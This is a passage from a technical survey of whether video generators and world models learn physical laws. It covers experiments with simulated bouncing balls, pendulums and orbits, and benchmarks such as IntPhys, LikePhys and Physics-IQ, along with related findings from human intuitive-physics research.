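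They then had versions of the same model redraw the faulty parts. Redrawing without guidance and redrawing with a depth map each brought 64 percent within 3 degrees, but the depth maps came from the distorted pictures and may have repeated the error. Outlines showing where the edges should go raised the figure to 68 percent, and to 73 percent when training also penalised edges that missed the vanishing point. All the versions used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so the autoencoder cannot explain why the other results were lower.

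The rise from 68 to 73 percent suggests that ordinary training lacks a constraint tying separate edges together, because the two versions differed only in the penalty. Another such penalty, from *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023), had no effect in the same setup. It gives some weight to edges in all directions, while the successful one concentrates on edges that are already nearly right. The missing constraint and the lack of precision may therefore be the same problem, if ordinary training teaches a network roughly where surfaces point but does little to correct the last few degrees.

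## Bouncing balls: a video model trained in a world with known laws

Stable Diffusion and Wan2.1 learned from huge collections of internet pictures and video. When one of them gets a scene right, it is hard to tell whether it worked out the answer or had trained on something very similar. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating all the training clips in a simulator. They then know every speed and size in the training data and can test the model on others. If the model has learned that a ball keeps its speed when nothing pushes it, this should hold at any speed, but if it relies on resemblance to the training clips, unfamiliar speeds should drift toward those in the clips.

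Kang, Yue and colleagues ran this experiment in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), using diffusion models with the same general design as Sora.

### Three laws, three million clips

The clips show coloured balls on a plain two-dimensional background. In some, a ball crosses the frame at constant speed; in others, two balls collide head-on and bounce apart without losing energy; in the rest, a ball moving sideways falls in an arc. All the balls have the same density, so their size determines their mass. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to show how fast each ball is moving, and generates the other 29.

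The balls in the training clips had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds of 1 to 4, in a world 10 units wide. Kang and colleagues tested the models on new clips within these ranges and on clips outside them, with smaller or larger balls or with speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6. They trained models with 22.5 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million clips. Only the autoencoder was pretrained, and they kept it fixed.

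To measure speed, a program found each ball's centre by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels, then calculated how far the centre moved between frames. The error for a clip with N balls and T usable frames is the average difference between the generated speed v and the correct speed v̂:

e = (1/NT) Σ |v − v̂|

For constant-speed motion, this method gave an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own clips, which is about the best score a model could get. Passing those clips through the autoencoder raised the error only to 0.0105, so compression cannot explain a much larger error.

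### Familiar speeds, new speeds and new combinations

Within the training ranges, larger models and more data reduced the error. For a ball at constant speed, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on 30,000 clips to 0.012, almost the minimum, for the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips.

Outside those ranges, the larger model's error was 0.427, more than 35 times as high. This error is less than a tenth of the speed of the fast test balls, but about equal to the speed of a typical slow one. More data did not reliably help either. A model with 89.5 million parameters had an error of 0.433 when trained on 30,000 clips, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better.

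The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used a puzzle simulator in which balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which allows 70 combinations. They trained the 456-million-parameter model on some of these and tested it on 10 they had held back. Ten people then judged whether the clips looked physically possible.

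| Combinations in training | Impossible clips, familiar combinations | Impossible clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the number of clips. The experiment does not fully separate the two, because each combination added 100,000 clips, making the largest training set ten times the size of the smallest. But the model trained on six combinations made few mistakes on those six, so more clips of the same scenes probably would not have helped much. Model size also mattered, and with 60 combinations the 89.5-million-parameter model produced impossible clips 24 percent of the time.

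A model could achieve these successes without learning general laws. Even the smallest training set showed every type of encounter between two objects, so a model could handle a new scene by combining encounters it had already seen.

### Copying similar cases

Kang and colleagues left a range of speeds out of the training clips to find out what the models did instead of applying a law. When a model was trained only on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, balls that started at a speed between those ranges tended to speed up or slow down toward one of them. When the gap was narrower, most balls kept their speed. In collisions, errors were similarly small for speeds surrounded by training examples and large for speeds beyond them.

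Kang and colleagues trained a model on clips of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, then tested it on slower balls. The generated balls moved too fast. When the researchers added mirror-image clips to the training data, in which balls moved left, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the three frames the model had received. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the most similar training clip instead of applying a general rule.

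Similarity here can't simply mean the closest velocity. A ball moving right at speed 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward ball in training and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one, so a model that copied the closest velocity would never reverse it. Adding the flipped clips also left a gap in the training velocities, from 2.5 leftward to 2.5 rightward, and the slow balls fall inside it. The reversals may therefore be the same kind of error as the jumps to either side of a gap in the earlier test. On either explanation, a model that had learned the law of inertia would not change a ball's velocity when nothing touches it.

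Kang and colleagues then tested which features the model kept when no training clip matched all of them. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model turned a blue ball into a blue square, and a red square into a red ball, as soon as it began generating frames. This happened in all 1,400 tests. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, the model changed a ball's size to match its colour. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, it made slow blue balls speed up. Across all the pairs, the model kept colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape, although the preference for size over speed was slight.

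The researchers think this order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Changing a ball's colour alters nearly every pixel in it, whereas turning it into a square mostly alters the corners. They tested this with rings, because turning a ring into a ball changes many pixels. The model no longer always preserved colour, and turned a red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring. This fits a training objective that penalises only errors in the picture.

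However, the colour and shape test is weaker evidence about physics than it may seem. In the training clips, every blue object was a square and every object kept its shape, so a blue ball forced the model to break one of these rules. A person would keep the ball's shape after a lifetime of seeing objects keep theirs, but this model was trained only on red balls and blue squares.

### How general is the failure?

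Kang and colleagues conclude on the project page of the same name that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling". Their evidence comes from toy images and small models, the largest with about a thirtieth as many parameters as the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. They also judged the models only by their output, although other researchers have read a ball's position and speed from a generator's activations.

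To test whether earlier training on internet video would help, they trained the open model Stable Video Diffusion further on the constant-speed clips. Its error was 0.051 within the training ranges and 0.908 outside them, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own 89.5-million-parameter model. This suggests that pretraining is not enough by itself. But Stable Video Diffusion did worse even within the training ranges, so it may have adapted badly to images so unlike its original training data.

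Kang and colleagues say that a person who has learned a physical law can easily apply it to new situations, though they also point out that scientists took centuries to formulate Newton's laws. They tested no people, and the comparison would be uneven anyway, because an adult has watched objects move at many speeds.

A different kind of network does extrapolate on the same simulator. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, built one that reduces each frame to a few coordinates and uses the first three frames to calculate their speed and acceleration. At every step it applies

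- new acceleration = old acceleration + correction
- new speed = old speed + acceleration × time step
- new position = old position + new speed × time step

The network learns only the correction. For a ball at constant speed, the right correction is zero however fast the ball is moving, so the design already contains the law of inertia. Averaged over five tasks, the network's position error was 0.044 within the training ranges and 0.057 outside them. A standard diffusion model's error rose from 0.069 within the ranges to 0.369 outside them. Without the built-in steps, the new network's error outside the ranges was 0.273. The clips therefore contain enough information to extrapolate from, but a network may need a suitable design to use it.

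Ordinary video transformers don't always fail outside their training range either. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on eight simulated robot tasks. When the number of cubes a robot pushed was new to the model, the similarity between the generated and correct pictures fell only from 0.955 to 0.954, on a scale where 1 means identical. When a robot arm reached outside its usual workspace, the error in the moving parts of the picture quadrupled. The cube test resembles Kang and colleagues' tests of new combinations, so its good result is perhaps not surprising.

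### A lamp in an earthquake

The best evidence against a general failure comes from larger models already trained on other video. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six such models, including Wan2.2 and a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, to a scene in which a lamp hangs from a ceiling on a rigid rod while an earthquake shakes the building. They simulated 5,206 clips using real earthquake records and trained small LoRA adapters on these clips with the usual denoising objective. They added no physics loss, which would have penalised the models for breaking an equation of motion.

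Each model received a first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, and numbers describing the ceiling's motion and the lamp's length. It then generated 12 seconds of video in two-second segments, continuing each time from the last two seconds of its own output. Before the extra training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests. Afterwards, Wan's typical error in the lamp's horizontal position was 19 millimetres, slightly less than one pixel, in cases outside the training data.

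The researchers also halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through some clips. Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases, which it could not have done by replaying a training clip.

The angle θ of the lamp from vertical obeys the equation

θ̈ + 2ζω·θ̇ + ω²·sin θ = −(ü/L)·cos θ

Here θ̇ and θ̈ are the first and second rates of change of the angle, ü is the ceiling's acceleration, and L is the pendulum's effective length. ω sets the pendulum's natural frequency, and ζ sets how quickly the swinging dies away. Li and colleagues tested three consequences of the equation and of the rod being rigid.

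| What the lamp should do | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|
| Swing most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm | 6 of 6 |
| Rise by the right amount as it swings, because the rod keeps it on a circle | 5 of 6 |
| Take longer over wide swings, given two seconds of earlier motion | 5 of 6 |
| Take longer over wide swings, given a single frame | 1 of 6 |

The slowing of wide swings is a subtle effect. If Tₙ is the time for a very small swing and θ₀ the largest angle, in radians, the time for a full swing is

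T = Tₙ(1 + θ₀²/16 + …)

Each swing of a lamp released from 60 degrees takes 7.1 percent longer than one released from 10 degrees. In the training clips, the part of the motion due to this difference had only 0.74 percent of the squared displacement of the swing itself, but five models still learned the effect. It remained when Li and colleagues replaced the two seconds the models were given with an artificial swing whose rhythm did not depend on its width, so copying the rhythm of those two seconds does not explain it.

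So training can teach a model a physical effect that contributes very little to the average error. The conditions were favourable, though, because the lamp hung against a black background, with no grass or foliage to compete with it, and the training objective gave extra weight to the foreground.

The models did much worse when given a single frame. When Li and colleagues released the lamp from 60 degrees with no shaking, two of the models left it hanging in mid-air in all 40 attempts. Others shrank the swing or got its timing wrong. Only Wan reproduced the slowing of wide swings, and it did so with three of four random seeds.

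Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't predict a pendulum's motion without its starting position and velocity. Two seconds of video show both, but a single frame shows only the position. Every training clip began with the object at rest, so a model could have treated the lamp as at rest too, but no training clip began with one at such a steep angle. The models that froze the lamp had produced realistic pendulum motion when given two seconds of video, so they had not simply failed to learn how pendulums swing.

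Imitation could also explain the frozen lamp. In training, a lamp at rest hung straight down, where it stays still until the ceiling moves. A model that matched the new frame to those clips would keep the lamp still. At 10 and 20 degrees, near the usual resting position, all six models made the lamp swing in at least 78 of 80 attempts. The failure at 60 degrees is therefore another case of a model doing badly outside its training range, even if it lacked the starting state rather than the law.

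A missing starting speed might also explain the ball that rolled over a hump higher than its starting point, since a ball that begins with a push can clear one. But it wouldn't explain why the balls in Li and colleagues' *Motion Without State* clips were fastest before the bottom of a dip, since a push doesn't change where on the track a ball should be fastest.

The lamp study also provides some evidence against case-based imitation. The training pendulums had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. When Li and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, Wan and two other models always produced swings whose timing implied a length outside the training range, in the correct direction. Wan's median error in length was at most 6.3 percent, whereas copying the nearest training clip would have given an error of 14 to 17 percent.

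Wan also took the length from the picture. When the researchers included a false length among the numbers they supplied, the timing of the swing still matched the lamp in the picture.

This was a much easier test of extrapolation than Kang and colleagues' test with balls. The time a pendulum takes to swing depends on the square root of its length, so these pendulums were only 7 or 8 percent faster or slower than any in training. Some of Kang and colleagues' balls were 50 percent faster than any in training, and others hardly moved. The lamp results show that a model can be accurate somewhat beyond its training examples, but not that it would be accurate after such large changes.

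Pretraining did seem to help here. Li and colleagues trained two networks on the same clips without a pretrained generator. On familiar scenes, these networks had about half of Wan's error, and they also learned to slow wide swings when given two seconds of motion. But their timing extrapolated to new lengths in 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When a scene contained three hanging objects, the pretrained models kept all three, while these networks merged them into one in the centre, where the object had been in every training clip.

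Sudden events remained difficult. Li and colleagues trained a version of Wan on a block that rocks from side to side as the floor shakes. A real block loses speed each time it hits the floor, but the generated block lost only 31 percent as much speed as it should have. The autoencoder preserved the full loss of speed when the researchers passed correct clips through it, so the error arose in generation. The researchers suggest impacts are hard to learn because they are brief, while gravity acts on the lamp throughout every swing.

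### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The lamp study counts a law as learned if the video obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. In the study of planetary orbits mentioned earlier, Vafa and colleagues held that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should also be able to apply it to a new task, such as calculating the force on a planet.

Their transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It received coordinates rather than video, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. To find the law implied by the forces it gave after further training, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described their strength. Newton's law is

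F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. When the researchers gave a simple model the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law, so the search method was not at fault.

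*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol. The encoding didn't show which intervals were close together in space, so the network had to learn this, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's internal representations with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. Without a planet's precise position, the network can't calculate the distance from the sun that Newton's law requires.

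Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added so they would learn to recover from small errors. The networks' internal representations depended on how many earlier positions they received. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe read the force better than the orbit's shape, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

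The equation for a short time step Δt helps explain the difference. If a is the planet's acceleration, its next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a·Δt²

A network that receives only the last two positions can compute every term on the right except the acceleration, which it has to calculate from gravity. A network that receives many positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue along it, as Kepler could before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses. The networks with the longer history also made better long-range forecasts, because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise.

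A network that fails to recover Newton's law may therefore still have learned more than surface statistics. The ellipse is a fact about the planet's orbit, and a network that uses it to predict the next position has a limited world model. Liu and colleagues did not change the encoded ellipse to check whether the network uses it. If it does, its predictions would work for ordinary orbits but could fail if a passing star pulled the planet off course.

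Video diffusion models that process all the frames of a clip together may be more like the network with the long history. They can fit a smooth path through the whole clip without calculating the forces on the ball at each moment. This would explain why Kang and colleagues found good results on speeds surrounded by training examples and poor results beyond them. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that fit curves will fail on unfamiliar kinds of motion where networks that calculate forces would succeed.

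## Telling possible from impossible events: IntPhys and V-JEPA

The tests with balls, lamps and planets all require a model to generate what happens next. Recognising an impossible event may be easier, and it does not require generating images. Psychologists have tested infants this way since the 1980s, because infants cannot say what they expect but do look longer at some events than at others.

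### What infants' looking times show

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the infants were used to it, the researchers placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box stood. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, and the researchers concluded that the infants knew the hidden box was still there. In this method, called violation of expectation, researchers take a stronger reaction to an impossible event as a sign that it broke an expectation.

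Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer argued in 1999 that infants look longer at the full swing simply because it contains more movement. The infants had also seen the full swing many times already, and infants sometimes prefer what is familiar. In a control experiment, Baillargeon and her colleagues had put the box beside the screen, out of its path, and the infants did not show the same preference. But psychologists still disagree about how much knowledge infants' longer looks are evidence of. A test for machines has to rule out the same kinds of simple explanation.

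### Four films made from the same frames

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method for computers. Its benchmark, IntPhys, tests whether a system expects objects to keep existing (permanence), keep their shape (shape constancy) and move without jumping from place to place (continuity).

A simple test of object permanence uses four films. Each begins with one or two objects. A screen rises and hides them, then drops to show one or two objects, so the four films cover every combination of beginning and ending. The two films in which the number of objects stays the same are possible, and the two in which it changes are impossible. The two possible films together contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones.

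To see why this helps, suppose that a system's prediction error for a film has three parts: b for the beginning, e for the ending, and an extra amount m if the ending contradicts the beginning. The total error for the two impossible films, minus the total for the two possible ones, is

(b₁ + e₂ + m) + (b₂ + e₁ + m) − (b₁ + e₁) − (b₂ + e₂) = 2m

A system therefore gains nothing from finding two objects harder to predict than one, because that difficulty cancels out. IntPhys counts a set as correct if the impossible films have the higher total. A harder version of the test compares films across different sets, so the system has to score each film without comparing it with its match.

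Riochet and colleagues also had 540 people rate the films one at a time. On the films testing continuity, their error rate was 28 percent when the object jumped in plain view and 47 percent when it jumped behind a screen, which is close to guessing. The researchers attribute these errors to limited attention, and the errors are not good evidence that participants believed objects could teleport.

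### What V-JEPA predicts

Meta's V-JEPA learns by predicting the hidden parts of videos and, as LeCun proposed, predicts their features instead of their pixels. An encoder network turns the visible parts into lists of numbers that describe them, and a second network uses these to predict the numbers for the hidden parts. The correct numbers come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that processes the whole video.

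Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA the first few frames of a short stretch of film and had it predict the features of the rest. They define surprise as the prediction error:

surprise = ‖p(f(past frames)) − g(future frames)‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p the predictor and g the copy that provides the correct features. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The researchers averaged surprise over the whole film and counted a pair as correct if the impossible film had the higher average.

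V-JEPA distinguished the possible film from the impossible one in 98 percent of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66 percent on GRASP, which uses simulated scenes to test a wider range of principles, and 62 percent on InfLevel, which uses films of real objects. Guessing would give 50 percent. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro when Garrido and colleagues asked them which film was impossible. For each system, the researchers used the number of frames that maximised its score, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

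The differences in surprise that produced the 98 percent result were small. For permanence, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible films and 0.56 for possible ones. The impossible event therefore added between 1 and 2 percent to V-JEPA's prediction error, and the rest came from the ordinary difficulty of predicting a film. That difference is enough when the films are matched, and the largest V-JEPA made errors on less than 0.3 percent of matched sets in the IntPhys test set. When it judged films one at a time, as people did, its error rates were 19 percent for permanence, 22 percent for shape constancy and 30 percent for continuity, compared with 24, 26 and 38 percent for people.

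V-JEPA did better on what happens to a single object than on how objects affect each other. On GRASP, a smaller version showed no reliable advantage over untrained networks on solidity or collisions. It scored 98 percent on whether an object needs support, but untrained networks scored 58 percent on the same videos, so some of the videos probably contained a simple visual cue. V-JEPA's failures on solidity and gravity in InfLevel are harder to interpret, because those tests depend on an earlier video that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time.

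Garrido and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the theory of core knowledge, which holds that humans are born with systems for reasoning about objects. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, scored above 70 percent on every IntPhys principle. This shows that a network can learn expectations about objects from video without built-in knowledge of them, but it does not show that infants learn them that way.

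### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are hidden. It also adds solidity to the principles tested. In one set of films, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way. The ball can keep rolling if the path is clear, but a film in which it keeps rolling despite the brick is impossible.

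| System | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned features | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned features | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Autoencoder latents | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | – | 96.4% |

The human score is based on the majority vote of three people. The models' scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so a score a few points above 50 percent is weak evidence that a model does better than chance. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

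V-JEPA's drop from 98 to 54 percent shows how narrow its success on the original test was. Bordes and colleagues think memory is part of the reason, because the models have to remember objects that stay hidden for longer. Moving cameras alone do not explain the drop, since scores were also close to chance with a fixed camera. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that a V-JEPA trained on video from cameras worn by young children also did poorly on IntPhys 2. But much larger versions scored below 60 percent too, so that result is weak evidence on whether a child's view of the world is enough to learn from.

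Cosmos's score of 85 percent on the original IntPhys shows that a network built to generate video can also learn to distinguish possible from impossible events, at least in simple scenes. Garrido and colleagues had credited V-JEPA's success to predicting features instead of pixels, but Bordes and colleagues group Cosmos with the pixel predictors because it predicts latents from an autoencoder designed to reproduce the picture. Unlike VideoMAEv2, Cosmos was trained to predict the future.

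### Testing a diffusion model by its denoising error

Most diffusion models don't predict the next frames from the previous ones, so they have no prediction error of this kind. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, used the error from the models' own training task instead. They added the same random noise to a possible and an impossible clip, and had the model predict the noise. The error for a clip x is the average of

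‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

over ten noise levels. Here ε is the noise they added, xₜ the noisy clip at level t, and ε_θ the network's prediction. Training reduces this error on real videos, so a lower error suggests that the model treats the clip as more probable. The model passes if its error is lower on the possible clip.

Yuan and colleagues made pairs of computer-rendered clips, one possible and one impossible, for 12 kinds of event, including colliding balls, pouring water and moving shadows. The best of 12 video generators, Hunyuan T2V, identified the possible clip 56.4 percent of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 reached 56.2 percent, but its results varied widely.

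| Event | Wan2.1 correct |
|---|---|
| Swinging pendulum | 87% |
| Falling droplet | 85% |
| Shadow as the light circles the scene | 83% |
| Dropped ball | 43% |
| Shadow of a moving object | 40% |
| Flowing river | 36% |

Some scores were far below 50 percent. In comparisons involving a pyramid of objects, the generator Mochi denoised the impossible clip more easily 84 percent of the time. A model that knew nothing about the event should score about 50 percent, so something in those impossible clips must have made them easier to denoise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion is sometimes visually simpler than possible motion. If so, a low score can reflect this visual simplicity, and the test underestimates what the model has learned about physics. The same effect would raise the score on events where the possible clip is simpler.

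When people rated generated clips for physical plausibility, their ranking of the models partly agreed with the ranking by denoising error. Kendall's τ was 0.44, which means the two rankings put about 72 percent of pairs of models in the same order. Denoising error had almost no correlation with how attractive a model's videos were.

### Passing without knowing the physics

A network trained only on photographs can pass many of these tests. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) fed each frame of a clip to such a network and measured how smoothly its features changed over time, for example how sharply they changed direction from one frame to the next. They used labelled pairs to choose the best layer and measure. Four networks scored 78 to 81 percent on the LikePhys clips, well above all 12 video generators, and 59 to 62 percent on IntPhys 2, above V-JEPA 2.

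Internò and colleagues do not claim that these networks represent physics. Their measures would give the same result for a film played backwards, even though a broken glass reassembling itself is impossible however smoothly it happens. The results show that many impossible clips contain a jerk or a jump that a system can detect without representing why the event is impossible. Matching the frames, as in IntPhys, doesn't remove this cue, because the cue depends on the order of the frames.

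Combining the four networks gave much higher scores, 98.3 percent on LikePhys and 93.3 percent on IntPhys 2. According to the paper, the combined system follows whichever network is most confident. The gain on IntPhys 2 is surprisingly large. If the four networks made independent errors, a majority vote with ties broken at random would be right about 66 percent of the time, and at least one network would be right about 98 percent of the time. The reported 93.3 percent is closer to the second figure, so the scores of the single networks are safer to rely on.

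Even V-JEPA's surprise doesn't always come from the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked when and where each violation became visible and measured the prediction error only there. On one set of continuity tests, a V-JEPA trained on children's head-camera video scored about 80 percent when they used the error from the whole picture, but only 54 percent when they used the error from the violation alone. Most of its success had come from other parts of the picture. A larger V-JEPA trained on internet video improved from about 68 to 73 percent with the same change, so its correct answers depended more on the violation itself.

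Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated unusual motion from impossible motion. In their clips, a ball above either a solid platform or an opening either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only with the platform, and falling only with the opening. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, with or without the platform. This ranking is correct for the opening but wrong for the platform, where a ball passing through solid material produced a lower error than one landing on it. The single threshold that Hristov and colleagues set for calling a clip impossible wrongly flagged every clip of a ball landing on the platform.

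These clips cover only one type of scene, and V-JEPA was already weak on solidity. A simple preference for one motion can't explain its 98 percent on the original IntPhys, because that preference would be wrong as often as right. But the experiment does show that a high prediction error alone doesn't mean a network has detected an impossible event. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) introduces IntPhys-X, a version of the test in which a system needs both the sound and the picture to find the impossible event. This should make purely visual cues less useful.

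Even a system that passes for the right reason may lack much of the information a generator needs. To detect that a ball has vanished behind a screen, it only has to predict that a ball should be there. To draw the ball coming out, a generator has to place it correctly in every frame, which requires its speed and direction. Internò and colleagues found that even their crude smoothness measures could pick out clips better than a generator's typical output from 16 of its attempts. Because detection can require less information than generation, a generator that draws impossible motion might still be able to recognise it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) uses the IntPhys and InfLevel films to look for signs of this ability in video generators' activations.

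### People get simple motion wrong too

In 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked university students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat. Many drew a path that kept curving. The ball actually rolls straight, because nothing pushes it sideways once it is out of the tube. If a video generator made this mistake, many people would take it as proof that the model had learned nothing about inertia.

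People do better when they only have to recognise the right answer. In 1985, Mary Kaiser, Dennis Proffitt and Kenneth Anderson found that people were more likely to choose the straight path when they saw the ball moving than when they looked at still drawings. The students' drawings therefore understated what people know about motion.

Many psychologists go further and think that people have an approximate physics simulator in their heads. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum made the best-known case for this in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013). They showed people towers of blocks and asked whether the towers would fall. They then wrote a program that estimated the position of each block with some random error, simulated the tower several times and counted how often it fell. Its answers closely matched people's, including some of their mistakes.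 On this account, people can misjudge a tower because they see the blocks imprecisely, even if their simulator works well.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus replied that simulation explains much less of human reasoning than this suggests. People know that water will stay in a sealed bottle however someone carries it, without knowing enough about the bottle or the journey to simulate either. They also objected that researchers had chosen tasks on which such models do well. A simulator that explains people's judgements about towers also needs to explain why they draw curved paths for balls.

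Ethan Ludwin-Peery, Neil Bramley, Davis and Todd Gureckis then looked for an error that a simulator should never make. In *Broken Physics* (2020), they showed people the start of a physical event and asked how likely various outcomes were. People often rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them happening at all. Someone who answers by running simulations and counting the results can't make this error. If a ball hits a wall in 12 of 20 simulated runs, it can't hit the wall and then fall into a hole in more than 12 of them. Random errors in the starting positions would change both counts but couldn't make the second larger than the first.

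This did not settle the dispute, because Ilona Bass, Kevin Smith, Elizabeth Bonawitz and Tomer Ullman showed that a simulator could make the same error if it tracked only the objects that seemed relevant to each question. The two questions could then lead to different simulations, whose counts need not agree. This explanation keeps the idea of a simulator but makes the simulator less complete.

The main issue in this argument was whether a particular kind of simulator could have made the mistakes, not how many there were. The same question applies to the generated balls that rolled over humps higher than their starting points. A generator that had a sound model of the track but estimated heights imprecisely should sometimes stop balls that ought to get over a hump, and sometimes let balls over when they ought to stop. Balls that nearly always get over are better evidence of a bias in how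 the generator represents or uses speed, though they do not show that it fails to represent speed at all.

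## Physics-IQ: comparing generated video with filmed experiments

Many of the tests so far used computer-rendered scenes, which a generator trained on real footage might handle badly just because they look unfamiliar. Motamed, Culp and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* by filming real experiments and having generators continue the films. Developers of video models now widely use their benchmark, Physics-IQ, which first appeared in January 2025.

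### How the test works

Motamed and colleagues staged 66 scenes, such as a kettlebell landing on a pillow and a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They ran each scene twice and filmed it from the left, centre and right, producing 396 eight-second clips. According to Internò and colleagues, 38 of the scenes involve solid mechanics, 15 fluids, 8 optics, 3 thermodynamics and 2 magnetism, so the overall score mostly reflects the first two categories.

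Each model has to generate the last five seconds of a clip. Models that accept video input receive up to three seconds of the preceding footage. The others receive only the last frame of that footage, called the switch frame. In the domino scene, the switch frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. Nearly all the models also receive a written description of the scene that does not reveal the ending.

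To compare the result with the real ending, a program marks the pixels that change noticeably from one frame to the next. It then compares these motion masks using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two masks share divided by the area that either covers. The benchmark has four measures:

- Spatial IoU compares where anything moved at any point in the clip.
- Spatiotemporal IoU compares the masks frame by frame, so the timing has to be right too.
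- Weighted spatial IoU compares how much movement each place had, which separates a pendulum from a ball that passes once.
- Mean squared error compares the pixels themselves, and so penalises an object that changes colour.

If a generated ball takes the right path two seconds late, it does well on spatial IoU and badly on spatiotemporal IoU. Calling the three overlaps S, T and W and the pixel error E, the combined score is

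score = 100 × [⅓(S/S₂ + T/T₂ + W/W₂) − (E − E₂)]

The values marked 2 come from comparing the second real take with the first, so a real repeat of the experiment scores 100. Real events never repeat exactly, and the two takes overlapped by only 0.68, 0.54 and 0.58 on the three measures. Pixel error hardly affects the score. Sora had the largest pixel error, which lowered its score by less than 3 points.

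### Scores and realism

Motamed and colleagues also measured how realistic the clips looked. They gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of clips of the same scene, one real and one generated, and asked it which was generated, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | Gemini spots the generated clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Video | 29.5 | 77.3% |
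| Lumiere | Video | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| VideoPoet | One frame | 20.3 | 85.4% |
| Lumiere | One frame | 19.0 | 79.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | 14.8 | 81.3% |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | 13.0 | 80.5% |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora made the most realistic clips and had the lowest physics score. Across all eight systems, the correlation between realism and physics score was −0.46, which is not statistically significant. Motamed and colleagues conclude that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism".

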